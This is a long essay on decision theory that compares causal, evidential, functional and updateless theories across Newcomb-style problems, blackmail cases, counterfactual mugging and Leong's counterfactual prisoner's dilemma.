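Hebbar is unsure whether option 2 or option 4 is better. The two options give different results when you find a proof, early in life, that either you will die soon or you will set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep you alive. Option 4 leaves the arrows into the choice in place, so burning the $10 is still good news about your survival, and you burn it. Option 2 cuts those arrows, so you keep the money. Hebbar doubts that anyone could be in this position, since it is hard to see how such a proof could exist unless the burning had some bearing on the death. Option 4 also seems more likely to favour cooperating with distant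 strangers on the grounds that people who reason alike will choose alike.

Both options forget downstream facts, and this suggests a repair for Principle F. As before, let K be what the person knows and C(*a*) the situation they imagine for option *a*. Then

for every F in K that is not downstream of the choice, and every option *a*, F is true in C(*a*).

This rule holds fixed everything you know except what depends on the choice you are making. Like Kment's rule, it lets facts vary if the decision affects them, but it counts logical as well as causal dependence.

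Forgetting a fact is different from supposing it false. In C(pay), the traveller is still in town, because payers end up there. The traveller also doesn't have to forget everything they learned on arrival. If they walked past the bank and saw that it was closed, they can keep assuming it is closed, because that doesn't depend on their choice, even though their seeing it does.

The repair changes what it means to imagine an option. In C(refuse), the traveller is in the desert and has refused nothing, because nobody has asked them for money. Schwarz noticed that FDT, too, sometimes judges an act entirely by situations in which the agent does not perform it. He thinks its defenders should describe such situations as what would happen if the theory recommended the act, not as what would happen if the agent performed it. In the repaired principle, "refuse" must likewise mean having a procedure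 that would refuse if asked.

### Transparent boxes and blackmail

The game with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker. The player sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. The predictor filled the second box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 on seeing the second box full, so its contents depend on that choice. If both amounts were fixed regardless of the choice, taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 would bring $1,000,000.

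MacDermott and colleagues give the predictor an accuracy of 99%. Consider a player who leaves the $1,000 if the second box is full and takes both boxes if it is empty. Forgetting the contents, their expected winnings are

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

A player who always takes both boxes can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under the repaired principle, even someone who can see the million should therefore leave the $1,000. Since this predictor is fallible, some people see a full box and take everything, and they end up with $1,000 more than those who leave the $1,000 behind.

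Blackmail reverses the advice about paying. In a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an AI system has become rich by trading stocks, and a researcher with its source code can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market and cost them both at least $150 million unless the system sends $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

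Once the virus is out, a system that keeps this fact fixed pays, because paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. But the release depends on the system's choice. If the system sets aside the fact of the release and works out what follows from each answer, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs nothing, because the researcher never attacks a system that would refuse. Leong had also remarked that blackmail seems to count against choosing the best option compatible with everything one knows.

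A second case from the same paper shows why the repair must not release too much. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher, again honest and a perfect predictor, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The researcher explains these rules in the message but doesn't reveal which case holds.

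An EDT agent that receives the message pays. Given the message, paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is one and a loss of $150 million. Yet paying does nothing to prevent the scandal. The repaired principle separates two facts that EDT runs together. Whether the message arrives is downstream of the choice, so the agent forgets it. The scandal is not downstream, so its probability goes back to 0.4% whatever the agent does. A system that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, and its average loss is

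0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.

A system that would refuse loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. Options 2 and 4 recommend refusing here, because only the message connected the scandal with the choice.

### Omega's coin

None of this helps the person Omega asks for money. In Nesov's problem, one arrow runs from the person's procedure to Omega's forecast, and arrows run from the forecast and the coin to the reward. The coin also determines whether Omega asks. No arrow runs from the procedure to the coin, because Omega tossed it fairly and *Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that the person's action changes nothing else in reality.

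The person therefore holds "tails" fixed in every counterfactual. They may let Omega's forecast vary with their answer, since it depends on that answer, but on tails they earn nothing whatever the forecast is. Paying is still worth −$100 and refusing $0. The commenter who raised the hitchhiker problem drew the same conclusion. Paying Omega does no good in the actual world, even if logical consequences are counted, so a person can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega.

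This depends on the toss being fair. If Omega instead placed the coin by hand, it could show heads to people who would pay on seeing tails, show tails to everyone else, and give $10,000 to whoever saw heads. The coin's position would then depend on the person's choice, so the repaired principle would have the person forget it. Someone who would pay would get $10,000, and someone who would refuse would get nothing. In Nesov's version, the same payer has an even chance of losing $100.

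The next table compares Principle F, the repaired principle and an updateless theory. The updateless theory also leaves out observations unrelated to the choice.

| Known fact | Downstream of the choice? | Principle F, keeping the known fact | Repaired principle | Updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller is in town | Yes | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| The second box is full | Yes | Take both | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
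| The virus is out | Yes | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Omega's coin landed tails | No | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The last two columns differ only on the mugging, which matters for how we explain the other cases. MacDermott and colleagues argue that FDT leaves the $1,000 in the transparent game because it is updateless, not because of its logical notion of causation, since an updateless form of CDT leaves the money too. They are right that the agent has to ignore some observation. But the game doesn't settle whether to ignore the box's contents because they are an observation or because they depend on the decision, and someone who accepts only the second reason has no grounds for paying Omega.

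Hebbar's full theory also includes a rule never to update on observations, which would lead an agent to pay Omega. Hebbar includes the rule because, without it, an agent that takes credit for the choices of everyone who reasons as it does would count some evidence twice. The argument from the hitchhiker does not use the rule.

### Schwarz's objections

So a refuser can accept the repaired principle without giving anything up, but not everyone thinks Principle F needed repairing. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, holds that how a choice came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do, so he would pay the blackmailer who asks for $1.

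One reply under Schwarz's post is that FDT would often pay too. Suppose ruin would cost $100,000. With probability *r*, the blackmailer threatens everyone, and otherwise only people who would pay. A payer always loses $1, while a refuser loses $100,000 with probability *r*. Paying is better on average whenever *r* is above 1 in 100,000, so FDT refuses only if the blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted this but answered that such a blackmailer is possible, and he still thinks refusing would be wrong in that case.

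A commenter offered a more everyday example, which Schwarz tidied up. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have paid him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. If Fred holds fixed the fact that he has $20 in his wallet, he ends up with $20 by keeping the money or $11 by returning $9, so keeping it is clearly better. If he treats Monday's payment as dependent on his choice, he ends up with $11 by returning the $9 or $10 by keeping it. FDT tells him to return the $9, and the commenter asked whether Fred was supposed to hallucinate a different sum in his pocket.

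The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case is harsher still. You choose between two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a live bomb in it. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box, and it errs once in 10²⁴ predictions. Because the bomb's presence depends on your choice, the repaired principle has you ignore it when you compare the boxes. The left-hand box then saves $100 at a one in 10²⁴ risk of death, so the principle recommends it to anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶, even though they can see the bomb.

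A more cautious repair drops a downstream fact only when keeping it would make an option strictly impossible. An agent who follows this rule pays a perfect driver and avoids the bomb, but refuses to pay a driver who errs once in a trillion trillion times. It is odd that so tiny a difference should matter so much. The cautious and full repairs agree about Omega, because the coin could have landed tails whether the agent pays or refuses.

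Defenders of FDT often reply that its followers do better in life. One commenter argued that with perfect predictors, the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT cannot occur, and that with imperfect predictors, they are less common than those in which FDT does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors to be fallible. He grants that selfish followers of FDT may often do better across a population, but he prefers to compare how agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to face it. CDT generally does better by that test, since a person who already sees the million gets more by taking both boxes. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

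Schwarz also thinks evolution or an engineer could give agents many of the benefits of FDT without FDT itself. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer even when following CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave them alone. A commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. The objection seems fair as far as Principle F is concerned, because giving the traveller a love of keeping promises explains why they would pay but doesn't settle what a traveller without that love should hold fixed.

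Schwarz's most searching criticism concerns which facts FDT holds fixed. In the transparent game, its followers do not hold fixed the fact that they see the million. Yet Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent is certain of following FDT and remains certain of this under every supposition, and he sees no reason for the assumption. It means that the agent cannot simply imagine being a different sort of person, but has to imagine that FDT itself gives a different answer to everyone who follows it, at any time in history.

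He illustrates the result with a person deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person miserable, but they would rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the person might never have been born, so under FDT they should have children. FDT thus treats a known fact, that the person exists, as dependent on their choice. If a contented life is worth 10, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0, then remaining childless is better by 10 to 2 when existence is held fixed. If existence depends on the choice, remaining childless is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that the father would have had a child anyway, which is worse than having children if that chance is below one in five.

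Several commenters replied that the story is inconsistent. They argued that the father's existence did not depend on his own choice in the way the child's does, so he had no reason to choose misery unless he was worried about his own father, and so on indefinitely. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the person has reason to believe the father faced the same choice. He thinks CDT and EDT can handle such a belief without paradox, and he asked to see FDT properly applied to the case before conceding anything.

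His own suggestion, to imagine being the kind of agent who chooses differently, seems to avoid the problem. Supposing that *I* am a different kind of person does not make my father different, but it would still change what a driver or a blackmailer expected, because their forecasts are about me. At least for the cases in the table, the repaired principle does not require the stronger supposition about FDT in general.

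### Which facts are downstream?

The argument about the father is over whether to draw an arrow from one person's choice to another's. In the easy cases, we know from the story who predicted whom, so we know where to draw the arrows. Without that information, there is no agreed way to draw them.

Defenders of FDT acknowledge the gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in favour of the theory, says that every formulation known to its writers needs a nontrivial account of logically impossible suppositions. The difficulty is making the account nontrivial. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions all the time, but they do it to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains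 a round square.

Weakening the logic creates other problems. An agent that supposes a false output while staying certain of elementary arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because the arithmetic implies a different output. It is also unclear whether FDT, if it gave a different answer to one problem, would still give the same answers to all the others. If not, Schwarz warns, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

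Leong proposes setting aside self-knowledge, which avoids supposing a contradiction, but one still has to know what else varies with the choice. This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways of intervening on a copy's policy, each with a diagram that fits the story. One changes only what this copy's source code physically compiled to, which leaves the twin unaffected, while the other changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin changes too.

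Hebbar hopes to define logical dependence through patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians often define causal structure. In the hitchhiker problem, someone who already knows the driver's forecast learns nothing more about where the traveller is from learning the traveller's decision. We should expect this pattern if one arrow runs from the decision to the forecast and another from the forecast to the rescue. But the same pattern would appear if both arrows were reversed, and Nisan's example of the guessed coin showed that probabilities can leave such questions open. Hebbar concedes that several diagrams can share one set of probabilities, but expects that with enough other facts in the diagram, some pattern will usually rule out the wrong ones.

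Logical facts raise a further problem. We can only test whether one fact is evidence about another while we are uncertain about them, and an agent may already know both. Hebbar considers returning the agent's model of the world to an earlier state, or somehow erasing the arguments that established the facts. A logical inductor, an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical statements step by step, would make this more precise, because one could go back to a step at which the answer was still unknown. It would still be unclear how far back to go.

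A different proposal works even for facts the agent already knows. Let *K*(*X*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *X*. Two strings share information if

*K*(*X*) + *K*(*Y*) > *K*(*X*, *Y*),

meaning that it takes less to produce them together than separately. Similarly, Hebbar suggests, two logical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs have parts in common, or more generally if the shortest convincing arguments for them do. The driver's forecast and the traveller's answer would pass this test easily, because both arguments run through the same decision procedure. A commenter noticed that it can detect only one kind of dependence. Two facts can also count against each other, but a proof of one never makes the other harder to prove. Sharing is also symmetrical, so one would still need the wider pattern of dependence to decide which way an arrow points.

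Hebbar recommends starting with an intuitive guess at the diagram, checking whether it implies the right independences, and revising it until it does. A proper formal theory would have to work without the guess. Another contributor doubts that such a theory is possible, because which mathematical facts count as upstream may depend on what the person asking imagines is making the change.

These gaps matter for Fred's wages and for the father, but little for Omega's coin. A fair toss and a person's decision share no computation, so none of the proposals gives a reason to draw an arrow between them.

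## What happens when both sides of the coin carry the same offer?

In Nesov's problem, someone who refuses to pay can dismiss the $10,000 because Omega pays it only on heads. In 2019, Leong and cousin_it independently thought of a version in which Omega can pay the money whichever way the coin lands. Cousin_it described it in a comment to Leong, who replied that the same argument had come to mind that morning. Leong wrote it up that December as the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma.

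### The game

Omega tosses a coin, tells the person how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Before the person decides, Omega predicts whether they would have paid if told the opposite result. It then pays them $10,000 if it predicted that they would have.

With two possible requests, there are four policies.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average before a fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|
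| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on heads only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Cousin_it was struck by the first and last rows, where someone who cares about their other self is certain to get $9,900 and someone who doesn't is certain to get nothing. Cousin_it could not think of a game in which the reverse was true. The coin's odds don't affect this comparison, because always paying brings $9,900 even if heads comes up only once in a million tosses. In Nesov's problem, the odds do matter.

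The two players in this dilemma are the person told "tails" and the person told "heads". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a player's four possible results "temptation", "reward", "punishment" and "sucker". The person told "tails" gets $10,000 (temptation) if they refuse but would have paid on heads, $9,900 (reward) if they would pay on both sides, and $0 (punishment) if they would refuse on both. They lose $100 (sucker) if they pay but would have refused on heads. Refusing is $100 better whatever the other player would do, yet both do worse if both refuse than if both pay. Unlike in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, only one of these players ever exists, and the other matters only through Omega's forecast.

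### What Leong concluded

Suppose someone who sees tails thinks only about tails, decides that paying would cost $100, and refuses. On heads they would have refused for the same reason. Omega foresees this, so they get nothing on either side, while an updateless agent gets $9,900.

This result is more awkward for refusers than Nesov's problem, where they could point out that among the people Omega asks for money, those who refuse end up $100 richer. In this game, people who never pay end up $9,900 poorer than people who always pay, and they are poorer in the actual world, the only one they claim to care about. Leong took the game to be a counterexample to the idea that we should consider only the branches of reality that fit what we know.

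Leong also concluded that we should judge policies rather than individual acts. Someone playing against an exact clone has a selfish reason to cooperate, because the clone will do the same. But the person told "tails" and the person told "heads" have seen different things, so Leong thought that one might pay while the other refused, and neither can persuade the other. Comparing whole policies then seems to be the only way to reach $9,900. Leong argued that once we compare policies, it is natural to treat the two sides of the coin alike and to pay in the original mugging too, given a reasonable attitude to risk. Leong considered judging acts in general and making an exception for such cases, but rejected this as unprincipled.

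### A reward in the actual world

The commenter who debated Principle F with Leong agreed that one should pay in this game, but for a different reason. A player's answers to the two requests come from the same reasoning, so if they pay on tails, Omega will have predicted that they would pay on heads and will give them $10,000 in the actual world. They don't need to care about a self who saw heads. In the original mugging, Omega pays nothing on tails, whatever it predicts, so only the other self could benefit. Someone can therefore consistently pay in this game and refuse in the original.

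According to the commenter, "considering other branches" can mean two things. The first is taking account of what one would have done on heads because Omega's forecast, and so one's actual reward, depends on it. The second is acting for the benefit of the self who saw heads. A selfish person has reason to do the first here, but would need to do the second to pay in Nesov's problem.

Leong conceded that paying in this game does not commit anyone to paying in counterfactual mugging. Demski had already drawn a similar distinction, between all-upside and mixed-upside cases, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning is better for the person in their actual situation. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the person no longer believes are real, and how large those gains look depends on the probabilities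 the person started with. In a 2020 follow-up, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong classed a version of the new game as all-upside.

Demski added that one can construct decision theories that succeed in all-upside cases without paying in mixed-upside ones, and found it plausible that the two need different mechanisms. That makes the halfway position look less ad hoc. The position also needs no exception for prisoner's dilemmas. If the two answers are linked, the rule that lets the hitchhiker's rescue vary with the choice also lets Omega's forecast vary here, and an agent following that rule still refuses in the mugging.

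A commenter under Leong's follow-up made the same point by considering people who would pay in the new game but not in the old one. These people will say that always paying is better even on the side of the coin that came up, so the example hasn't convinced them to consider the other side. The commenter also noted that not all updateful agents end up with $0, since an EDT agent that sees enough correlation between its two answers pays and gets $9,900. Leong replied, "Point noted."

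This is easy to miss, as another LessWrong discussion shows. The game was a prisoner's dilemma against the version of oneself who saw the other side of the coin, with Omega supplying that version's move. One participant expected Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory to defect because it cannot improve anything about the real situation, the same reason it refuses the mugger. Someone replied that the theory's output also determines what the other version does, and therefore what Omega really predicts. The first participant accepted the correction.

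### Are the two answers linked?

We can test both positions by holding tails fixed, as Principle F requires. Let *h* be the probability that the person would have paid on heads. If *h* is the same whatever they do on tails, then

paying is worth $10,000 × *h* − $100, and

refusing is worth $10,000 × *h*.

If the two answers are independent, refusing is worth $100 more than paying for every value of *h*. If they always match, paying is worth $9,900 and refusing is worth $0. The coin lands tails in both calculations, so Principle F permits both. The game therefore counts against the principle only if one also assumes that the answers are independent.

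That assumption fits poorly with the rest of Leong's argument. Someone who refuses on tails gets $0 only if they would also have refused on heads. Leong relied on this in a later discussion, saying that a person who acts updatefully after one result must do so after the other. It's fair to expect this of a consistent reasoner. But a person who expects it of themselves can also infer that if they pay, they will probably get the $10,000. The argument works only against people who reason the same way after either result and ignore this when they compare their options.

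Leong ignored it because of the method of erasing self-knowledge, under which a person should be able to imagine paying on one side and refusing on the other. The commenter replied with an example in which two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a green-walled room and the other in a blue-walled room. We would still expect both agents to make the same choice, and "heads" and "tails" are like the wall colours. After more thought, Leong agreed that an agent might know it would act alike in both cases without yet knowing how it would act. Omega's forecast would then depend on the agent's choice, and paying would bring the $10,000. The concession seems right to me only to the extent that the agent's choices in the two cases are linked, so we need to examine how strong that link is.

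The commenter overstated the resemblance by calling the game exactly equivalent to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the very choice the player is making, so the predictor's accuracy is enough to link the forecast to the choice. In Leong's game, Omega forecasts the answer to a different request. Even an infallible Omega can predict "pay" on heads for someone who refuses on tails. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) proposes a theory of choice on which the prediction would still have been correct if the player had decided otherwise. That is enough to justify taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't link the forecast about heads to the answer on tails. That link has to come from the player reasoning in the same way about two nearly identical requests.

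It doesn't have to be a strong link. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000, and who each receive $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Each prisoner is a rough replica of the other, so one's choice can serve as a prediction of the other's. Let *r* be the smaller sum divided by the larger. By EDT's standard, leaving the money is better if a prisoner's confidence that the two choices match, averaged over the two things they might do, is above

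(1 + *r*)/2.

The threshold is 50.05% for Lewis's sums and 50.5% for Omega's $100 and $10,000. Few people who thought about the two requests would put the chance of giving the same answer to both as low as 50.5%.

Lewis would take the $1,000 even if he were certain that both prisoners would choose alike, because his choice has no effect on whether he gets the million. Schwarz likewise counts cooperating with a twin among FDT's "insane" recommendations. A causal decision theorist can admit that the answers on heads and tails almost certainly match and still refuse Omega, because paying on tails would not cause a different answer on heads. They expect to leave with nothing, but they have already accepted the same kind of result in Newcomb's problem, so Leong's game gives them no new reason to change their view.

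### Asking for $200 on one side

Leong conceded that a link would explain why one should pay, then tried to remove the link. Suppose Omega asks for $200 on tails but still asks for $100 on heads. A consistent person who would pay $100 on heads might not pay $200 on tails. Leong suspected that the person would then have to compare policies after all.

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who always pays gets $9,800 on tails and $9,900 on heads, while someone who never pays gets nothing. But refusing is still better if the answer for the other side of the coin is fixed.

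When both sums are $100, one description fits both requests: Omega wants $100, and will pay $10,000 if the person would have paid on the other side. Someone who decides from that description alone is answering a single question. Making the sums unequal removes the shared description, so she faces a different question on each side. This could matter to a follower of FDT, who imagines changes in what Yudkowsky and Soares call "all and only" the things that depend on the output of her decision procedure, because that output may differ between $200 and $100.

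*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that logical links are brittle in just this way. Two real agents who try to follow the same ideal theory will approximate it differently. Neither is then running the other's algorithm, and an agent that counts only the logical effects of its choice will defect. Unequal payoffs may cause similar trouble even for ideal agents. The post suggests that they could solve it by choosing as if they did not know which side of the game they were on. In Omega's game, that would mean choosing one policy for both sides of the coin, as Leong wanted. (A commenter thought the post took the rules for logical diagrams too seriously, since such diagrams are practical models and different agents may reasonably draw them differently.)

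But the same post points out that a correlation can survive small differences that would break a strict logical link. Omega also makes both requests to the same person, with the same brain and the same history up to the toss, so the two versions of that person are more alike than two separate agents would be. To answer the requests differently, the person would need a limit between $100 and $200 on what they would pay, and it is hard to see why anyone would have one there when the reward is $10,000. Lewis's formula shows how little the extra $100 changes for someone who takes correlations into account.

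| Omega asks on tails | Always-payer's gain on tails | Confidence in a match needed to pay on tails |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $9,900 | 50.5% |
| $200 | $9,800 | 51% |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 75% |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | 95% |

A large gap between the two sums could break the link, since many people who would risk $100 on heads might balk at $9,000 on tails. But without the link they also lose the selfish reason to pay, so refusing on tails is not obviously a mistake. If they would have paid on heads regardless, they can refuse on tails and still collect $10,000. If they would have refused on heads regardless, paying on tails would only cost them $9,000.

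### A dollar against a million

In 2026 Leong published *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, explaining that the original dilemma had been less helpful than hoped. In the refined version, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the person would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything except the prediction and asks the person for $1. After the person decides, Omega opens the envelope, and if it predicted a refusal, it does $1 million worth of damage to them.

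Whichever way the coin lands, always paying now costs $1 and never paying costs $1 million. The confidence you need that your answers on both sides would match falls to 50.00005% for paying to be justified. If the answers are independent, refusing is still better by $1.

One reader refused because the self on the other side of the coin did not exist and so could not suffer. Another answered that Omega would then correctly predict a refusal on that side and do the damage in reality. The person's decision does not cause the prediction, but both result from how the person decides. Someone else objected that Omega was now extorting money rather than offering a bribe, and that giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong replied that we should assume that nobody will ever know, that refusing will not deter Omega, and that Omega will never do this again. A further reader asked why the new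 version should persuade defenders of CDT, who already know that they lose in games with Omega.

It matters that the envelope is sealed. If the person could read "would have paid" before deciding, the forecast would be a known fact, and under Principle F they would keep it fixed and save their dollar by refusing. Revealing forecasts can also make accurate forecasts impossible. For example, no pair of forecasts can be right about someone who, on tails, does whatever the envelope says they would do on heads and, on heads, does the opposite of what it says they would do on tails.

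### Refusing here and paying there

Leong had once been sceptical about paying in counterfactual mugging, but said in a comment under *Decision Theory is multifaceted* that the new game had overcome those doubts. That post argues that some decision problems may have no clear answer until we fill in missing details. The post's writer was not persuaded. Before the toss, the best plan is to pay on both sides. But a person who already knows that the coin landed tails can refuse while still being someone who would have paid on heads, and so get $10,000 instead of $9,900.

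Leong answered that this is impossible to arrange. A person who commits to that policy before the toss gets the $10,000 only half the time, while a person who decides to refuse after seeing the coin will refuse whichever side they see and get nothing. The writer replied that Leong was assuming that people choose a policy at the beginning and stick to it, and that it was unclear where this assumption came from. Leong eventually ended the exchange, thinking the writer was confused but allowing that the writer probably thought the same of Leong.

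The writer is right that one of the four policies, paying on heads and refusing on tails, brings $10,000 on tails. Someone who followed it out of superstition would collect the money. But the writer's argument for refusing on tails applies equally to heads, so a person persuaded by it would refuse on heads too. Omega would know that and wouldn't give them the $10,000.

The exchange also shows a gap in Leong's claim about policies, because the writer was judging policies too. Given tails, always paying is worth $9,900 and paying only on heads is worth $10,000, so a person who compares policies while taking tails as given will refuse. MacDermott and colleagues explain that acting as one would have committed to act requires two separate changes: choosing a decision rule instead of a single decision, and no longer conditioning on what one has observed. Leong's argument supports the first change,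 but paying in Nesov's problem also requires the second.

They also find that being updateless makes no difference when an agent plays an ordinary one-shot game against its twin. If the people told "heads" and "tails" count as twins, the person told "tails" can pay Omega in Leong's game while still taking tails as given, provided that person lets the twin's answer vary with their own. If the two don't count as twins, the person will pay only by also setting aside the fact that the coin landed tails, which a refuser in the original mugging won't do.

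## What follows if the principle is given up altogether?

A person can pay in Leong's two-sided game while holding fixed the fact that the coin landed tails, but someone who wants only money can't do this in counterfactual mugging, because paying leaves them $100 poorer in every situation where the coin landed tails. Nesov's reason for paying requires them to give up Principle F and compare how each option turns out under both heads and tails. Updateless theories do this for every decision.

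### Choosing a policy before looking

An updateless agent still uses information, because the policy it chooses in advance can assign different acts to different observations. Suppose someone looks out of the window each morning before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = P(rain) × (value of π(rain) in the rain) + P(dry) × (value of π(dry) in dry weather).

The first term depends only on what the person does in the rain, and the second only on what they do in dry weather. They can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best act for each kind of weather separately, which is what an updateful agent does anyway.

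Omega's game does not come apart like this. Let *a* be 1 for a policy of paying on tails and 0 for a policy of refusing. Then

V = 0.5 × (−$100 × *a*) + 0.5 × ($10,000 × *a*).

The agent's answer on tails also appears in the heads term. An updateful agent that has seen tails drops the heads term, while an updateless agent keeps it. So giving up Principle F in this way matters only when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another, which usually requires someone who can predict the agent.

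MacDermott and colleagues write the value of a policy, for FDT and for an updateless form of CDT, as

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

D̃ is the rule that produces the decision D from whatever the agent observes, and d̃ is one possible rule, such as "pay if asked". Unlike in their formula for ordinary CDT, the agent sets the rule instead of the single act, and there is no term for observations. Applying their approach to Omega's game shows why an agent needs both changes. The table gives the value of paying minus the value of refusing.

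| | Takes tails as given | Does not take tails as given |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the act | −$100 | −$50 |
| Sets the rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

Paying has an expected gain of $4,950 only if a person both sets aside the knowledge that the coin landed tails and compares rules instead of single acts. If they compare rules but still take tails as given, the rule "pay" costs $100. If they set aside the coin's result but vary only the act, Omega's forecast stays fixed, so paying costs $100 half the time and brings nothing in return.

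An agent can be updateful or updateless, and can count evidential, causal or logical dependence, which gives six theories. Plain EDT and CDT are updateful, while FDT is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues work out what each theory does in three problems. Counterfactual mugging is not among them, but the results for it can be derived from their definitions. All three updateful theories refuse to pay, because once an agent conditions on tails, its money depends only on whether it pays. All three updateless theories pay, because they do not condition on tails, and a policy of paying goes with a prediction of paying.

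| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
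| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

In every row, the agent pays Omega if and only if it takes only one box in the transparent game. The repaired principle, which keeps known facts unless they depend on the choice, fits no row, because an agent who follows it takes only one box, leaving the $1,000, but refuses to pay Omega.

The table also shows that a person can pay Omega without solving the problem of logical dependence. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary probabilities, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

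### At least as good, but measured from where?

Soares and Fallenstein defend policy selection with a short argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An updateful agent's responses to all possible observations together make up a policy. An agent that selects policies can choose that one, and often should, because conditioning on what one has seen is usually best. But it can also choose policies that an updateful agent would abandon partway through, such as paying Omega. Since it has every option the updateful agent has and more, its best policy must be at least as good.

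The argument is correct if "good" means good on average before any observation. The agent that selects policies can still do worse after a particular observation, and on tails it ends up $100 behind. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He measures a theory by how well a population would do if something, such as education, made everyone in it follow that theory. That is clearer, but for counterfactual mugging one still has to decide whether the population is everyone who plays or only those who have seen tails.

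A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought that a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage supports policy selection. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions ranks acts by expected utility, where an "act" is anything that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A policy of paying Omega is an act in this sense, because it assigns −$100 to tails and $10,000 to heads. But Savage's theory also ranks acts given that the coin landed tails, and refusing comes first in that ranking, so the theorem supports each side from its own standpoint.

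Even "before any observation" can mean different times. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant of their blackmail case, in which the researcher works from a copy of the trading system's original code. The system knows this and may rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. It would benefit from becoming a system that refuses blackmail, because the researcher could foresee this from the original code and would not blackmail it. A system that follows CDT has no reason to make this change, since nothing it does now can physically affect the old copy. It might spend $49 million to avoid the change, because once the virus is released, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. An updateless form of CDT also pays the blackmailer.

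Updateless CDT can fail to pay Omega for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor uses the agent's DNA at birth. If Omega did this, no policy the person adopted later could cause a different forecast. A policy of paying would then have an expected cost of $50 before the toss and no benefit. So the "pay" for updateless CDT in the table assumes that Omega bases its forecast on something the person's policy can still affect. FDT does not need that assumption, because it treats the forecast as depending on the same function however early Omega made it.

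### A version from academic philosophy

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar theory by another route. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so under standard decision theory she accepts every piece and ends up 9 worse off than if she had taken none.

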